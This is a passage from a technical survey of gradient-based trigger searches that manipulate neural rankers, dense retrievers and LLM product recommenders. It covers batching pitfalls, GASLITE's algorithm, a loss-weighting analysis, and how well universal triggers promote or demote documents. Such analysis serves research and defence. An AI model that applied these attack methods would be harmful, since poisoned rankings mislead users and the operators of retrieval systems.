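$$\sum_{q \in B} E_q(q)^{\top} E_p(a) = \Big(\sum_{q \in B} E_q(q)\Big)^{\top} E_p(a).$$

The program can add up the query vectors once and treat the whole batch as a single query. Li and colleagues, and Ben-Tov and Sharif, use the average of the query vectors instead of the sum.

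A training set may hold hundreds of thousands of queries, and many programs use a different batch at each step. According to Li and colleagues, the code by Zhong and colleagues typically does this. The simplest mistake is to compare losses from different batches. Suppose the trigger has a loss of 5.0 on one batch and 6.0 on the next, harder one. A swap that lowers the loss on the harder batch to 5.8 is an improvement, but a program that compares 5.8 with the stored 5.0 will reject the swap. When the next batch is easier, the same program may accept a swap that raises the loss on that batch. The program therefore has to measure the current trigger's loss again on every new batch.

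Even with that precaution, the search can undo its own work. The program might adopt a swap that lowers the average loss by 2 on one batch, then reverse it because it raises the loss by 3 on the next. This is more likely with small batches because a few unusual queries can determine the result. Changing batches also causes a problem for AGGD, which skips the top tier of tokens after a failure because it has already tested them, even though it tested them on different queries. For random-position HotFlip, changing batches can help because retesting a position no longer repeats exactly the same test.

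One protection is to judge every change on a fixed set of queries. In their training runs, Su and colleagues compared each new passage with the old one on validation data before making the replacement, so the passage could not get worse on that set.

Li and colleagues report that their shortcut made single passages less reliable. Over five runs against Contriever on Natural Questions, the success rate had a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with 3 for the original code. The extra variation disappeared with ten passages. Li and colleagues suggest that a sum of many gradients is steadier than one gradient from an average query, but by the equation above, the two are equivalent on the same batch, apart from a constant factor. The extra variation probably comes from something else, such as the number of queries that each program uses per step.

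Changing the sample at every step can also make a trigger general. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, used GCG to promote a made-up coffee machine in the recommendations of Llama 2, an open language model that read ten product descriptions in one prompt. When they fixed the product order during the search and shuffled it for testing, the trigger for one machine hurt it about as often as it helped. When they drew a new order at each iteration, the resulting trigger helped more often. Each trigger was made for one product and one request, so it was universal only across orderings of the list.

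In the same experiments, the machine's rank got worse for some iterations before it reached first place. GCG's loss measured how likely the model was to begin its answer with the chosen product, which is related to rank but not identical. The loss can also get worse when a GCG program always adopts the best swap in its sample, because the sample may not contain an improvement.

### GASLITE: many swaps from one gradient

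All three searches change at most one token per gradient, whereas GASLITE, which Ben-Tov and Sharif designed for dense retrievers, can change 20. It runs as follows with their usual settings.

1. Average the vectors of the sample queries to get one target vector.
2. Start from 100 tokens of ordinary text.
3. Make 50 copies of the trigger, change one random token in each, and average their gradients.
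4. Pick 20 positions at random.
5. At the first of these positions, take the 128 tokens with the best scores. Discard any that would not survive conversion to text and back.
6. Measure the exact similarity between the target vector and the passage with each remaining token, and keep the best. The current token is also a candidate, so the similarity cannot fall.
7. Do the same at the next position, starting from the updated trigger, until all 20 are done.
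8. Return to step 3, and stop after 100 rounds.

This search tests each position thoroughly, as random-position HotFlip does, but uses one gradient for 20 positions. The gradient is out of date by the second position, though averaging it over 50 variants may reduce the damage.

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared GASLITE with three other searches, giving each 4,000 seconds to build a 100-token trigger for queries about Harry Potter, using the retriever E5. The other three were GCG, the random-position HotFlip code of Zhong and colleagues, and ARCA, an earlier search that averages gradients at one position at a time. GCG tested 512 swaps per step, about 2% of its pool of candidate swaps. Over five runs, GASLITE reached the highest similarity with the least variation, and its passage appeared in the top ten for more than 65% of Harry Potter queries.

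This test compared complete programs, so it doesn't show how much the choice of positions mattered. An ablation that removed one part of GASLITE at a time gives a better idea. The full version reached the top ten for 84.6% of the queries used in the search. That fell to 80.7% with one random position per step instead of 20, 74.4% without the check on written-out text, and 71.2% without gradient averaging. The one-position version is essentially random-position HotFlip with a better gradient and the text check. On this evidence, the quality of the shortlist matters more than how the search distributes its tests.

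Replacing the single target vector with separate similarities for every query caused the biggest drop in success. Removing gradient averaging as well lowered success to 7.2%. The two formulas have the same optimum, so the loss must come from slower optimisation, which is also Ben-Tov and Sharif's explanation. They add that their code favours the single vector.

### Searches with extra constraints

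*SilentRetrieval* describes a search that changes several tokens jointly. At each step it finds the three positions with the largest gradients, takes ten candidate tokens for each, and runs a beam search over the combinations. It also rejects text that a language model finds too improbable, a common test for nonsense. The results are for per-query attacks, in which each query gets its own document. On Contriever, with 361,000 passages from Natural Questions and Wikipedia, the documents reached the top ten for 84.6% of queries, compared with 79.8% for a version that changed one token at a time. Joint changes make sense under a fluency limit, since a new noun may read badly until the verb beside it changes too.

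In the same experiments, GASLITE reached 76.8% and random-position HotFlip reached 72.3%. The gap was much larger in Ben-Tov and Sharif's own single-query test on Contriever, where HotFlip succeeded for 49% of queries and GASLITE for all of them. One likely reason is that the *SilentRetrieval* comparison required fairly fluent text from GASLITE but not from HotFlip.

*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three gradient searches on Llama 3.1 8B, with the model ranking a whole list. The searches were the GCG method of Kumar and Lakkaraju; RAF, which adds a readability term to the token search; and StealthRank, which looks for text that is fluent and free of advertising phrases. Each search optimised a trigger for one product using that search's own ranking prompt, and *GEO-Bench* then tested the triggers under a different prompt. The average gain was between 1.3% and 3.1%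 of the distance from last place to first, less than a third of a place in a list of ten. GCG's figure is based on only 30 products, because the released code produced valid triggers on one of the five datasets.

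## What should the search minimise: one score, a pair or a whole list?

So far the loss has mostly been the target document's own relevance score, with the sign reversed for promotion. But a manipulator cares about rank, which also depends on the competitors' scores. Rank can't serve as the loss because it changes only when the target document's score passes a competitor's. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't guide a HotFlip search. Researchers have instead used several differentiable losses, some comparing the target document with one competitor and others with the whole list.

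For rankers that score each document separately, the choice of loss makes almost no difference to a per-query trigger, because all the usual losses lead the search to the same tokens. It matters for a universal trigger because each loss gives some queries more influence than others.

### The losses

Let $s$ be the target document's score with the trigger in place, and let $a$ be the score of the anchor, a competing document that the target has to beat. The formulas below are for promotion. Demotion reverses the signs and needs an anchor that starts below the target.

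The simplest loss is $-s$. Wang and colleagues averaged it over many queries, so their search maximised the mean relevance score. They had trained their ranker on pairs of documents to score the relevant one above the irrelevant one, but their attack's loss did not include the scores of competing documents. *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also maximised a mean score, over groups of about 22 queries on the same topic.

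A pairwise loss depends on the difference between $s$ and $a$. The hinge loss is

$$\max(0,\ \beta + a - s),$$

where $\beta$ is a margin. It reaches zero once the target document leads by $\beta$, and stays there. The logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{a-s})$, is a smooth version that approaches zero without reaching it.

Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, used hinge losses to attack image search. They wanted to minimise the sum of an image's ranks over several queries. They rewrote this goal as a set of inequalities, one for each query and competing image, and gave each inequality a hinge loss with a margin of zero. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, adapted the idea to text. Their method replaces words with synonyms to promote a document for one query, and its loss adds up the hinges over every other document in the list:

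$$\sum_j \max(0,\ \beta + a_j - s).$$

Listwise losses come from the training of rankers. ListNet, a method from 2007, converts the scores into the probability that each document comes first. For the target document this top-one probability is

$$P = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + \sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

If the goal is to put the target document first, the loss is $-\log P$, which equals $\log(1 + \sum_j e^{a_j - s})$. With a single competitor, this is the logistic loss again.

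ListMLE uses the probability of a complete ordering. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) gives the formula as

$$-\sum_i \log \frac{e^{f_{\pi(i)}}}{\sum_{j \ge i} e^{f_{\pi(j)}}},$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the document that should be in place $i$ and $f$ is its score. The formula treats a ranking as a series of choices: the first document from the full list, the second from those left, and so on. Suppose the desired ordering has the target document first and the others in their present order. The target document's score then appears only in the first term, and the rest are constants. For a trigger search, this version of ListMLE is the same as the ListNet loss.

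The closest substitute for rank is a smooth count of the competitors ahead:

$$1 + \sum_j \sigma(a_j - s), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A competitor far ahead adds nearly 1, one far behind adds nearly 0, and one with the same score adds 0.5. This loss is a helpful comparison, though the trigger experiments described here don't use it.

### Why the losses agree on a single query

None of the papers cited here derives the following result, but it needs only the chain rule. On a cross-encoder or a dense retriever, adding a trigger to the target document changes $s$ and leaves every competitor's score as it was. Each loss above becomes a function of a single changing number, so its gradient at trigger position $i$ is

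$$\nabla_{e_i} L = \frac{dL}{ds}\,\nabla_{e_i} s = -w\,\nabla_{e_i} s, \qquad w = -\frac{dL}{ds}.$$

The weight $w$ is the rate at which the loss falls as the target document's score rises, and it is the same for every token and position. The HotFlip score of a swap becomes $-w\,(e' - e_i)^{\top}\nabla_{e_i} s$. Multiplying all these scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so all the losses produce the same shortlist.

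The exact tests agree as well. Each loss falls as $s$ rises, so the candidate with the highest score also has the lowest loss.

| Loss | Weight $w$ |
|---|---|
| Mean score | 1 |
| Hinge, one anchor | 1 if $s < a + \beta$, otherwise 0 |
| Logistic, one anchor | $\sigma(a - s)$ |
| Hinge, whole list | number of competitors with $a_j > s - \beta$ |
| ListNet, or ListMLE with the target document first | $1 - P$ |
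| Smooth rank count | $\sum_j \sigma(a_j - s)\,[1 - \sigma(a_j - s)]$ |

There are some exceptions. When a hinge loss reaches zero, so does its weight, and the gradient no longer favours any token over another. ListMLE can have a negative weight if, for example, the desired ordering puts the target document tenth, because the loss then penalises it for outranking the nine documents that should be above it. If the loss also includes a fluency term, the weight affects the balance between rank and fluency.

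The result applies to the single-word attack by Karmakar and colleagues, who chose positions by the gradient of a hinge loss over the whole list. They would have chosen the same positions using the gradient of the plain score, unless the target document already led every competitor by the full margin.

### Three queries

A universal search multiplies each query's gradient by that query's own weight, then averages the results over many queries. Suppose there are three queries with one anchor each. The anchor leads the target document by 0.5 on the first query and by 6 on the second, while the target already leads by 4 on the third.

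| Loss | Close (0.5 behind) | Hopeless (6 behind) | Already won (4 ahead) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | 0.62 | 0.998 | 0.02 |
| Hinge, margin 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Smooth rank count | 0.235 | 0.002 | 0.018 |

The mean score weights all three queries equally, so the search may keep improving the target document's score on a query it has already won. The hinge and logistic losses put little weight on the won query, but they give the hopeless one at least as much weight as the close one. The smooth rank count puts 92% of the total weight on the close query.

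These weights can change which token the search chooses. Suppose token A raises the target document's score by 1 on the close query, token B by 2 on the hopeless query, and token C by 3 on the won query. Each leaves the other two queries unaffected. The table shows how much each loss should fall.

| Token | Mean score (sum) | Logistic | Hinge | Smooth rank count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.235 |
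| B | 2 | 2.00 | 2 | 0.005 |
| C | 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.053 |

The mean score selects C, the hinge and logistic losses select B, and the smooth rank count selects A. Computing the exact losses gives the same choices. Only A changes a rank, because it moves the target document from 0.5 behind the anchor to 0.5 ahead.

The smooth rank count isn't always the best choice. Four swaps as good as B would win the hopeless query, but its weight is only 0.002, so the search will probably never make the first swap. If the target document is far behind on every query, the search concentrates on the few with the smallest gaps, because a gap of 6 has about seven times the weight of a gap of 8.

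Dividing the score differences by a constant before applying the sigmoid spreads the weight more evenly across queries. With a constant of 3, the close query's share drops from 92% to 48%. A program could start with a large constant and reduce it as the differences shrink.

Real documents also differ in how easily they move in the ranking. In the experiments by Karmakar and colleagues, inserting a single word was most likely to raise documents that started at about ranks 40 to 80 in a list of 100. They suggest that documents near the top already have scores close to the maximum, while those near the bottom are too far from the query's meaning for one word to help. Any rise in rank counted as a success, so documents at the bottom that failed couldn't pass even the one just above them.

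### Weights over a whole list

The summed hinge loss compares the target document with every competitor. With a margin of zero, it weights each query by the number of competitors ranked above the target, so a target at rank 81 has a weight of 80 and one at rank 3 has a weight of 2. A universal search with this loss therefore concentrates on the queries where the document ranks worst. This makes sense if the aim is to improve the average rank, but it is a poor way to get documents from rank 15 into the top ten.

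Zhou and colleagues' loss has these weights. They changed an image's pixels slightly to raise its rank for one or more queries at once. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their strongest attack moved images from the middle of the list to the top 2.1% on average with one query, but only to the top 17.9% with ten. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a change that brings an image closer to one query may take it further from another. The experiments don't show whether different weights would have reduced the decline.

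ListNet's weight, $1 - P$, is close to 1 unless the target document has a good chance of coming first. In a long list, the ListNet loss therefore behaves much like the mean score, except that it puts little weight on queries where the document already clearly ranks first.

The smooth rank count has its largest weight where many competitors score close to the target document, so a small rise in its score passes many of them at once. But overtaking 20 documents around rank 500 counts for as much as overtaking 20 near the top, which few manipulators would want.

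A listwise loss can be unsuitable for promoting a document. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, compared several of these losses for training rankers that resist attack. They point out that a document can jump from last place to first without greatly changing the overall distribution of scores, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. An attacker who tried to maximise this divergence would have the same problem, because the gradient would weight the target document's score by its current top-one probability minus its original one. That difference is almost zero for any document near the bottom.

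A loss can weight each competitor by the value of overtaking it, which favours the top of the list. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) used this kind of weighting to push relevant images down. It multiplied each pair's gradient by the change in NDCG that swapping the two images would cause. NDCG measures ranking quality and weights a result in place $i$ by $1/\log_2(i+1)$. A result's weight therefore increases by 0.71 when it rises from tenth place to first, but by only 0.026 when it rises from 100th to 50th.

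*Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* left out a smooth version of NDCG because it needed too much memory. This would be less of a problem for a trigger search, where only one document's score changes. The program can compare that score with the other documents' fixed scores instead of sorting the whole list again.

Weighting the queries also adds very little computation on a dense retriever. The program can replace the plain average of the query vectors with a weighted average and recompute the weights at each step. It still needs only one backward pass through the passage encoder.

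### Choosing an anchor

Comparing the target document with a single anchor document is simpler than comparing it with the whole list, but it requires choosing the anchor. When a ranker scores each document separately, the anchor's text affects the loss only through its score, so choosing an anchor amounts to choosing a score threshold for each query.

Suppose the target document has a score of 2, the top document has 8, and the tenth has 2.5. The gap is 6 and the logistic weight is 0.998 if the top document is the anchor, compared with a gap of 0.5 and a weight of 0.62 if the tenth is. The tenth document is the natural anchor if the aim is to reach the top ten, because the target gets there by overtaking it.

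Using the top document for every query makes nearly all the gaps large, because most target documents in promotion experiments start far down the list. The logistic weight is above 0.95 whenever the gap is more than 3, so the search gives almost equal weight to every query, as it would with the mean score, until the target document gets close to the top on some of them.

In *Order-Disorder*, Liu, Kang and colleagues joined the top three passages into one long anchor. This anchor's score needn't match that of any real competitor, so beating it doesn't guarantee any particular rank. Since they made a separate trigger for each query and passage, any mismatch shouldn't have affected how the loss ranked the tokens.

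### How Pairwise Anchor-based Trigger generation works

*Order-Disorder* uses this anchor in its Pairwise Anchor-based Trigger generation (PAT) method. PAT runs on a stand-in model called Pairwise BERT. Despite its name, the model processes each passage separately with the query, and only the loss compares two passages.

Pairwise BERT outputs two numbers for each passage. The loss subtracts the anchor's pair of numbers from the target passage's pair, applies a softmax to the result, and takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the target passage should rank higher. If $m$ is the difference between a passage's two outputs, this simplifies to

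$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,m_{\text{anchor}} - m_{\text{target}}}\right),$$

which is the logistic loss. The final ranking uses only one of the two outputs, so the loss doesn't measure quite the same thing as the ranking score. The difference is probably small, because training pushes the two outputs in opposite directions.

PAT writes its trigger from left to right:

1. A language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how well it continues the trigger so far.
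2. The program adds a bonus to tokens that appear in the anchor or that the ranker associates with the query.
3. It turns these scores into a soft word and adjusts the mixture by gradient descent to lower the pairwise loss.
4. It takes the tokens with the highest adjusted scores as candidates.
5. It ranks the candidates by the relevance score plus two terms for camouflage. One measures fluency, and the other measures how naturally the trigger and the passage go together.
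6. It keeps the ten best partial triggers and moves on to the next position. After six words, it returns the best one.

A HotFlip search can return to a position and replace its token, but PAT never revises an earlier word. Its beam of ten partial triggers makes up for some of this.

The pairwise loss affects only step 3, because the final choice in step 5 uses the plain relevance score. The anchor may have more influence through the bonus in step 2, which favours words from the top three passages. Liu, Kang and colleagues tested PAT without its camouflage terms and with a greedy search in place of the beam, but not without the anchor. We therefore can't tell how much the pairwise loss contributed to PAT raising 96% of the passages on the stand-in models.

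### When the loss falls but the rank doesn't improve

Tokens B and C lowered a loss without changing any rank, but a token can also lower the loss while making the ranks worse. Suppose a token raises the target document's score by 2 on the hopeless query but lowers it by 1 on another query, where the document was leading by 0.5. The logistic loss falls by 1.98 on the first query and rises by 0.50 on the second, so the total falls. But the document's rank doesn't change on the first query, and it loses its lead on the second.

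The mean score can also make the search reject a useful token. A token that adds 1 on the close query and subtracts 3 on the won query lowers the mean, even though it would have overtaken the anchor on the close query and kept a lead of 1 on the other.

With a margin of 1, the hinge loss limits how many competitors can rank above the target document. Each competitor that is ahead or level adds at least 1 to the loss, so the number ahead can never exceed the loss, and a loss below 1 means the target is in first place. However, a fall in the loss from 7 to 5 may not change the target's rank. With a margin of zero, even a very low loss doesn't guarantee a high rank. If fifty competitors each lead by 0.01, the loss is only 0.5, but the target is at rank 51.

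Only the shortlist needs a differentiable loss, so the search can avoid part of this problem by using a different criterion for its exact tests. PRADA, for example, keeps a synonym only if it improves the document's actual rank. A universal search could likewise choose the swap that puts the target document in the top ten for the most queries. Many swaps would tie, because most move no document into or out of the top ten, but the search could use a smooth loss to break the ties.

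Ranking the target document against the whole list takes little extra computation because the competitors' scores don't change. For 100 queries with 100 documents each, computing all the scores once takes 10,000 cross-encoder runs, fewer than the 15,000 used in a single step of 150 exact tests. After that, the program can find any new rank by comparing the target document's score with the stored scores.

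### Models that read the candidates together

The derivation fails if the trigger can change the competitors' scores. *InsertRank* (2025) describes pointwise, pairwise and listwise reranking with language models. A pointwise model scores one document at a time, so the derivation holds. The derivation fails for pairwise models, which compare two documents, and for listwise models, which rank a whole list, because words in one document can affect how the model processes the others.

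Even if the model produces a score for each document, as the listwise rerankers in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) do, the gradient of a pairwise loss then has two parts. For the logistic loss,

$$\nabla L = \sigma(a - s)\,(\nabla a - \nabla s).$$

A token can lower the pairwise loss by raising the target document's score $s$ or by lowering the anchor's score $a$. Suppose one token only raises $s$ by 1 and another only lowers $a$ by 2. Even with a single query, a search that maximises $s$ would choose the first token, while a search that minimises the pairwise loss would choose the second. When a listwise model gives no scores, the search needs a loss based on the generated text.

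The derivation can also fail on an ordinary cross-encoder if a competitor carries the same trigger, which is quite possible because anyone can copy a universal trigger. If the trigger raises every document's score by the same amount, the ranking does not change. A search that measured its success against unmodified competitors would not detect this.

### Has anyone tested the losses against each other?

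No published experiment on text triggers seems to change only the loss. Liu, Kang and colleagues compared PAT with the soft-word method from *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, which uses a plain relevance score. But they ran the two on different models, because the soft-word method needed a ranker trained to score single passages. Their HotFlip baseline used the same pairwise loss as PAT, so the large gap between HotFlip and PAT must come from other parts of the methods.

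Gong and colleagues adapted both PAT and the soft-word method to groups of queries. For each of 29 topics, they took a passage with a very low average rank and tried to raise it for all the topic's queries. The soft-word method raised passages by 245 places on average and PAT by 208. This slightly favours the plain score, but PAT also had to produce fluent text that suited the passage.

In the same test, pasting one randomly chosen query from the topic into the passage raised it by only 74 places on average, but 2.9% of the results reached the top 50, compared with less than 0.5% for either gradient method. A pasted query probably helps a lot with similar queries and very little with the rest. Gong and colleagues' own method did much better, with an average rise of 521 places and 18.4% in the top 50. It also maximised the mean score, but a language model had first rewritten the passage to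 cover the topic, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the loss.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from image search. Li, Ji and colleagues made universal perturbations, each a single pattern of small pixel changes added to many query images to spoil the results. They used a classification loss, a pairwise loss and a listwise loss on six retrieval models. The table shows the average percentage by which each perturbation reduced retrieval quality.

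| Retrieval model | Classification loss | Pairwise loss | Listwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, max pooling | 15.5 | 44.4 | 48.3 |
| AlexNet, generalised-mean pooling | 43.5 | 54.1 | 56.9 |
| VGG-16, max pooling | 61.8 | 66.9 | 68.0 |
| VGG-16, generalised-mean pooling | 57.6 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| ResNet-101, max pooling | 31.3 | 59.7 | 62.6 |
| ResNet-101, generalised-mean pooling | 23.8 | 66.7 | 68.5 |

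The listwise loss did best on all six models, but only by one to four points. Replacing the classification loss with either ranking loss made a much larger difference on most models. The pairwise and listwise versions also sampled their comparison images differently, so the difference in loss may not account for the whole gap between them.

These results may not carry over to text triggers, because changing the query image alters its distance from every image in the collection, whereas a trigger changes the score of one document. It would be simple to test this directly on text by changing only the weight each query receives and keeping the ranker, queries, starting tokens and number of exact tests the same.

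## How well do universal triggers work against BERT rerankers?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from one experiment by Wang and colleagues. Their universal triggers of three or five tokens moved documents an average of 63% to 89% of the way to the top or bottom of a list of 100. However, they appear to have measured this on the same queries they used to find the triggers, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a newer reranker.

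### Universal and per-query triggers compared

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the standard BERT model with a pairwise loss, one to rank pages from ClueWeb09, a large web crawl, and the other to rank MS MARCO passages.

The attack on the first ranker used 200 ClueWeb09 queries. The attack on the second used 1,000 MS MARCO queries and 200 from TREC-DL, an evaluation series that uses the same passages. The paper calls this combined set TREC-DL. Each query had a list of 100 documents, from which the researchers randomly drew ten in the top half to demote and ten in the bottom half to promote. The trigger went at the start of the document and had five tokens on ClueWeb09 and three on TREC-DL.

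The table gives the average normalised shift, where 100% is the largest possible shift. The last column applies the universal result to a document that starts in the middle of its half.

| Test | Per-query triggers | Universal trigger | Universal effect on one document |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClueWeb09, demotion | 86% | 84% | from rank 25 to 88 |
| ClueWeb09, promotion | 81% | 63% | from rank 75 to 28 |
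| TREC-DL, demotion | 94% | 81% | from rank 25 to 86 |
| TREC-DL, promotion | 97% | 89% | from rank 75 to 9 |

Both kinds of trigger moved documents much further than the same number of random tokens did.

On ClueWeb09, using one trigger for every query was only two percentage points less effective than using per-query triggers for demotion, but 18 points less effective for promotion. This would make sense if per-query promotion relies heavily on inserting the query's own words, which a universal trigger can't do. The TREC-DL results fit this explanation less well, because the drop was 13 points for demotion and only eight for promotion.

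Wang and colleagues suggest that TREC-DL documents moved further because they are short passages, so a few added tokens make up a larger share of the text. Three of the four comparisons support this. In the fourth, universal demotion was slightly weaker on TREC-DL, perhaps because the trigger had three tokens instead of five.

The formula in the paper divides each shift by the number of places below the document. This is correct for demotion, but for promotion, a document that rose from rank 90 to rank 10 would score 800%, and one that started at rank 100 would require dividing by zero. The published promotion results are all below 100%, so the experiment presumably divided by the number of places above the document. The formula also ignores the direction of the move, so a document that moved the wrong way would count as a success. This could inflate the scores of the random tokens, which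 aren't chosen to push documents in one direction.

Anand and colleagues almost certainly misread the table's ClueWeb09 percentages as places when they reported a rise of 63 places and a fall of 84 in their survey. Documents drawn evenly from the top half of a list of 100 can fall only about 75 places on average, so an average fall of 84 is impossible. A normalised rise of 63% is roughly 47 places.

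The survey adds that demotion appears easier than promotion. That is true of the universal triggers on ClueWeb09, but on TREC-DL promotion worked better.

### A simple count matched the search

The per-query demotion searches often chose the same few tokens. Wang and colleagues list the triggers for the top document of 40 randomly chosen ClueWeb09 queries, on subjects from keyboards to income tax, and 19 of the 40 contain the word "acceptable". The universal demotion trigger also contained it.

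They then built a trigger without any universal search, using the five tokens that occurred most often in the per-query triggers. Adding these tokens to top-ranked documents moved the documents down 83 places on average, compared with 79 for the trigger from the universal search. Both averages must come from documents very near the top of the list, because an average fall of 83 places requires an average starting rank of 17 or better.

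The four-place difference is too small to show that counting is better. It comes from one dataset and one direction, and the paper reports no variation between runs. But the search did not beat a simple tally of results for individual queries, as it should have, since it was designed to find the best trigger for all the queries.

One explanation is that demoting tokens act almost independently, so a given token lowers the score by roughly the same amount regardless of the query and the other tokens. If so, the best universal trigger is the five tokens with the largest individual effects, and searching over combinations would not improve on it. Per-query searches would also pick those tokens most often.

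The choice of loss may also have helped the count. The universal search minimised the average score, so it could keep lowering the scores of documents that were already near the bottom. A count gives every query equal weight, however far its score can fall. Alternatively, the universal search may have stopped too early, at a point where no single replacement lowered the average further.

The result is encouraging for researchers who want to understand a ranker. It means that per-query demotion triggers are already largely universal, so the ranker must have learned that certain words signal irrelevance whatever the user asks. The signal seems to depend partly on where the word appears. When the search replaced the five tokens that had the largest gradients instead of adding five at the start, "acceptable" appeared in seven of the 40 triggers.

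Wang and colleagues report no such comparison for promotion. Counting words could work there too, because query words differ between queries and most would have low counts. Words for natural disasters, such as "tornadoes", recurred in the per-query promotion triggers, and the universal promotion trigger contained similar words.

### Would the triggers work on new queries?

Wang and colleagues describe searching for triggers on all the queries and then report results for the same set. Neither the paper nor the instructions published with the code mention held-out queries, so the percentages in the table are best read as results on training data.

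How much lower could the results be on new queries? A trigger of five tokens can't hold much information about 200 queries, which limits how closely it can fit them. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, turns this into a worst-case estimate. Let $M$ be the number of possible triggers and $N$ the number of queries, and assume that the new queries come from the same source as the old ones. Then, with 95% confidence, the true average shift of any trigger is below its measured average by no more than

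$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln 20}{2N}}.$$

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so $M$ is $30{,}522^5$ for the five-token triggers on ClueWeb09 and $30{,}522^3$ for the three-token triggers on TREC-DL. The limit is 37 percentage points with 200 queries on ClueWeb09 and 12 points with 1,200 queries on TREC-DL, provided that one trigger served all 1,200.

| Test | Measured shift | Lowest plausible shift on new queries |
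|---|---|---|
| ClueWeb09, demotion | 84% | 47% |
| ClueWeb09, promotion | 63% | 26% |
| TREC-DL, demotion | 81% | 69% |
| TREC-DL, promotion | 89% | 77% |

The real loss is probably much smaller, because the calculation allows for the unluckiest choice among all possible triggers. So the TREC-DL triggers almost certainly work on new queries of the same kind. The evidence that triggers can promote documents on ClueWeb09 is weaker.

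The recurring tokens are further evidence that demotion triggers can work across queries. Almost half of the 40 per-query searches produced "acceptable", even though each search used only one query. A word that suited only one query would not keep reappearing for others.

These results don't extend to queries from a different source, and promotion triggers may be more sensitive to such a change. Many of the recurring promotion tokens concerned medicine, nature, religion or ethnicity. By Wang and colleagues' count, around 24 of the 200 ClueWeb09 queries were about diseases, so a medical word could raise some scores by matching the topic. Topic matching on these queries can't be the main reason for the result, because even a perfect rise on all 24 would contribute only 12 points to an average of 63%. But a trigger could lose some of its effect on queries about other topics, such as sport or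 software.

### Why did another HotFlip search do so badly?

In *Order-Disorder*, Liu and colleagues ran HotFlip as a baseline, and it barely worked, even though it searched for a separate six-word trigger for each query and passage, which should be easier than finding a universal one. The table compares HotFlip with PAT and with pasting in the query, for passages from the bottom of a list of 1,000. Both stand-in models are built on BERT. The first imitates a larger BERT ranker, and the second imitates MiniLM, a compact cross-encoder.

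| Method | Passages that rose | Average rise | Reached top 100 | Reached top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, first model | 68.8% | 173 places | 0.5% | 12.7% |
| HotFlip, second model | 69.2% | 151 places | 0.6% | 13.4% |
| PAT, first model | 96.2% | 472 places | 22.0% | 48.8% |
| PAT, second model | 96.0% | 486 places | 25.8% | 51.4% |
| Pasted query, first model | 100% | 985 places | 98.5% | 100% |
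| Pasted query, second model | 100% | 958 places | 93.8% | 99.0% |

HotFlip moved the average passage about 15–17% of the way to the top. Wang and colleagues used a similar method with fewer tokens and moved documents 81–97% of the way.

The most obvious difference is the starting position. A document at rank 75 of 100 is already among the collection's 100 best keyword matches and may need only a small increase in score, while a passage at rank 998 of 1,000 usually has little to do with the query.

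A later experiment shows that this can't be the whole explanation. In *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) ran Wang and colleagues' per-query attack on the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 passages for each of 1,000 MS MARCO queries. They searched on a stand-in model and tested the triggers on MiniLM, which makes the task harder. With a good stand-in, 85.9% of the passages reached the top 50. The HotFlip search in *Order-Disorder* got at most 0.2% of passages into the top 50, even when tested on the model used for the search.

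Trigger length probably accounts for part of the gap, since Chen and colleagues allowed up to 12 tokens. With the same limit, PAT brought 20.1% of passages into the top 50 on MiniLM, compared with 10.2% for six-word PAT triggers in the original test on that model. If doubling the length only doubles PAT's success rate, it is unlikely to raise HotFlip's from almost nothing to 86%.

The remaining difference is the search method. Wang and colleagues started from mask tokens and used beam search to choose combinations. Liu and colleagues started from the word "the" repeated six times, tried the 50 best tokens at every position, and made the single replacement with the lowest loss. This kind of greedy search can get stuck when two tokens have to change together.

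The pairwise loss in *Order-Disorder* is a less likely cause, because for a single query it should favour almost the same tokens as the plain relevance score.

Two details in the results suggest that the search was not working properly. About 31% of the passages did not rise at all on the model that supplied the gradients, even though they had started at or near the bottom of the list. Triggers also normally succeed more often on the model they were made for, but when Liu and colleagues tested these on the larger BERT ranker, the share of passages that rose went up from 69% to 87%. The average rise shrank from 173 places to 43. The baseline is therefore better evidence of how this implementation performed than of what HotFlip can do.

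PAT's results also understate what a token search can achieve, because of its camouflage terms. Without these terms, PAT brought 30.0% of passages into the top 100 on the first model and 39.6% on the second.

### Pasting in the query is hard to beat

In *Order-Disorder*, the baseline of simply pasting in the query beat both token searches by a wide margin. Chen and colleagues found that Wang and colleagues' attack could beat this baseline, but only with a stand-in model that closely imitated MiniLM. The table shows how often the lowest-ranked passages reached the top of MiniLM's list.

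| Stand-in's training data | Share of MiniLM's top ten reproduced | Token search: top 10 | Token search: top 50 | PAT: top 10 | PAT: top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings for 6,837 MS MARCO queries | 73% | 61.5% | 85.9% | 6.2% | 20.1% |
| Rankings for 200 MS MARCO queries | 41% | 9.0% | 25.4% | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| Natural Questions | 27% | 17.7% | 47.6% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Pasting in the query moved 47.8% of passages into the top 10 and 78.3% into the top 50. The token search does better than this in the first row and much worse in the other two.

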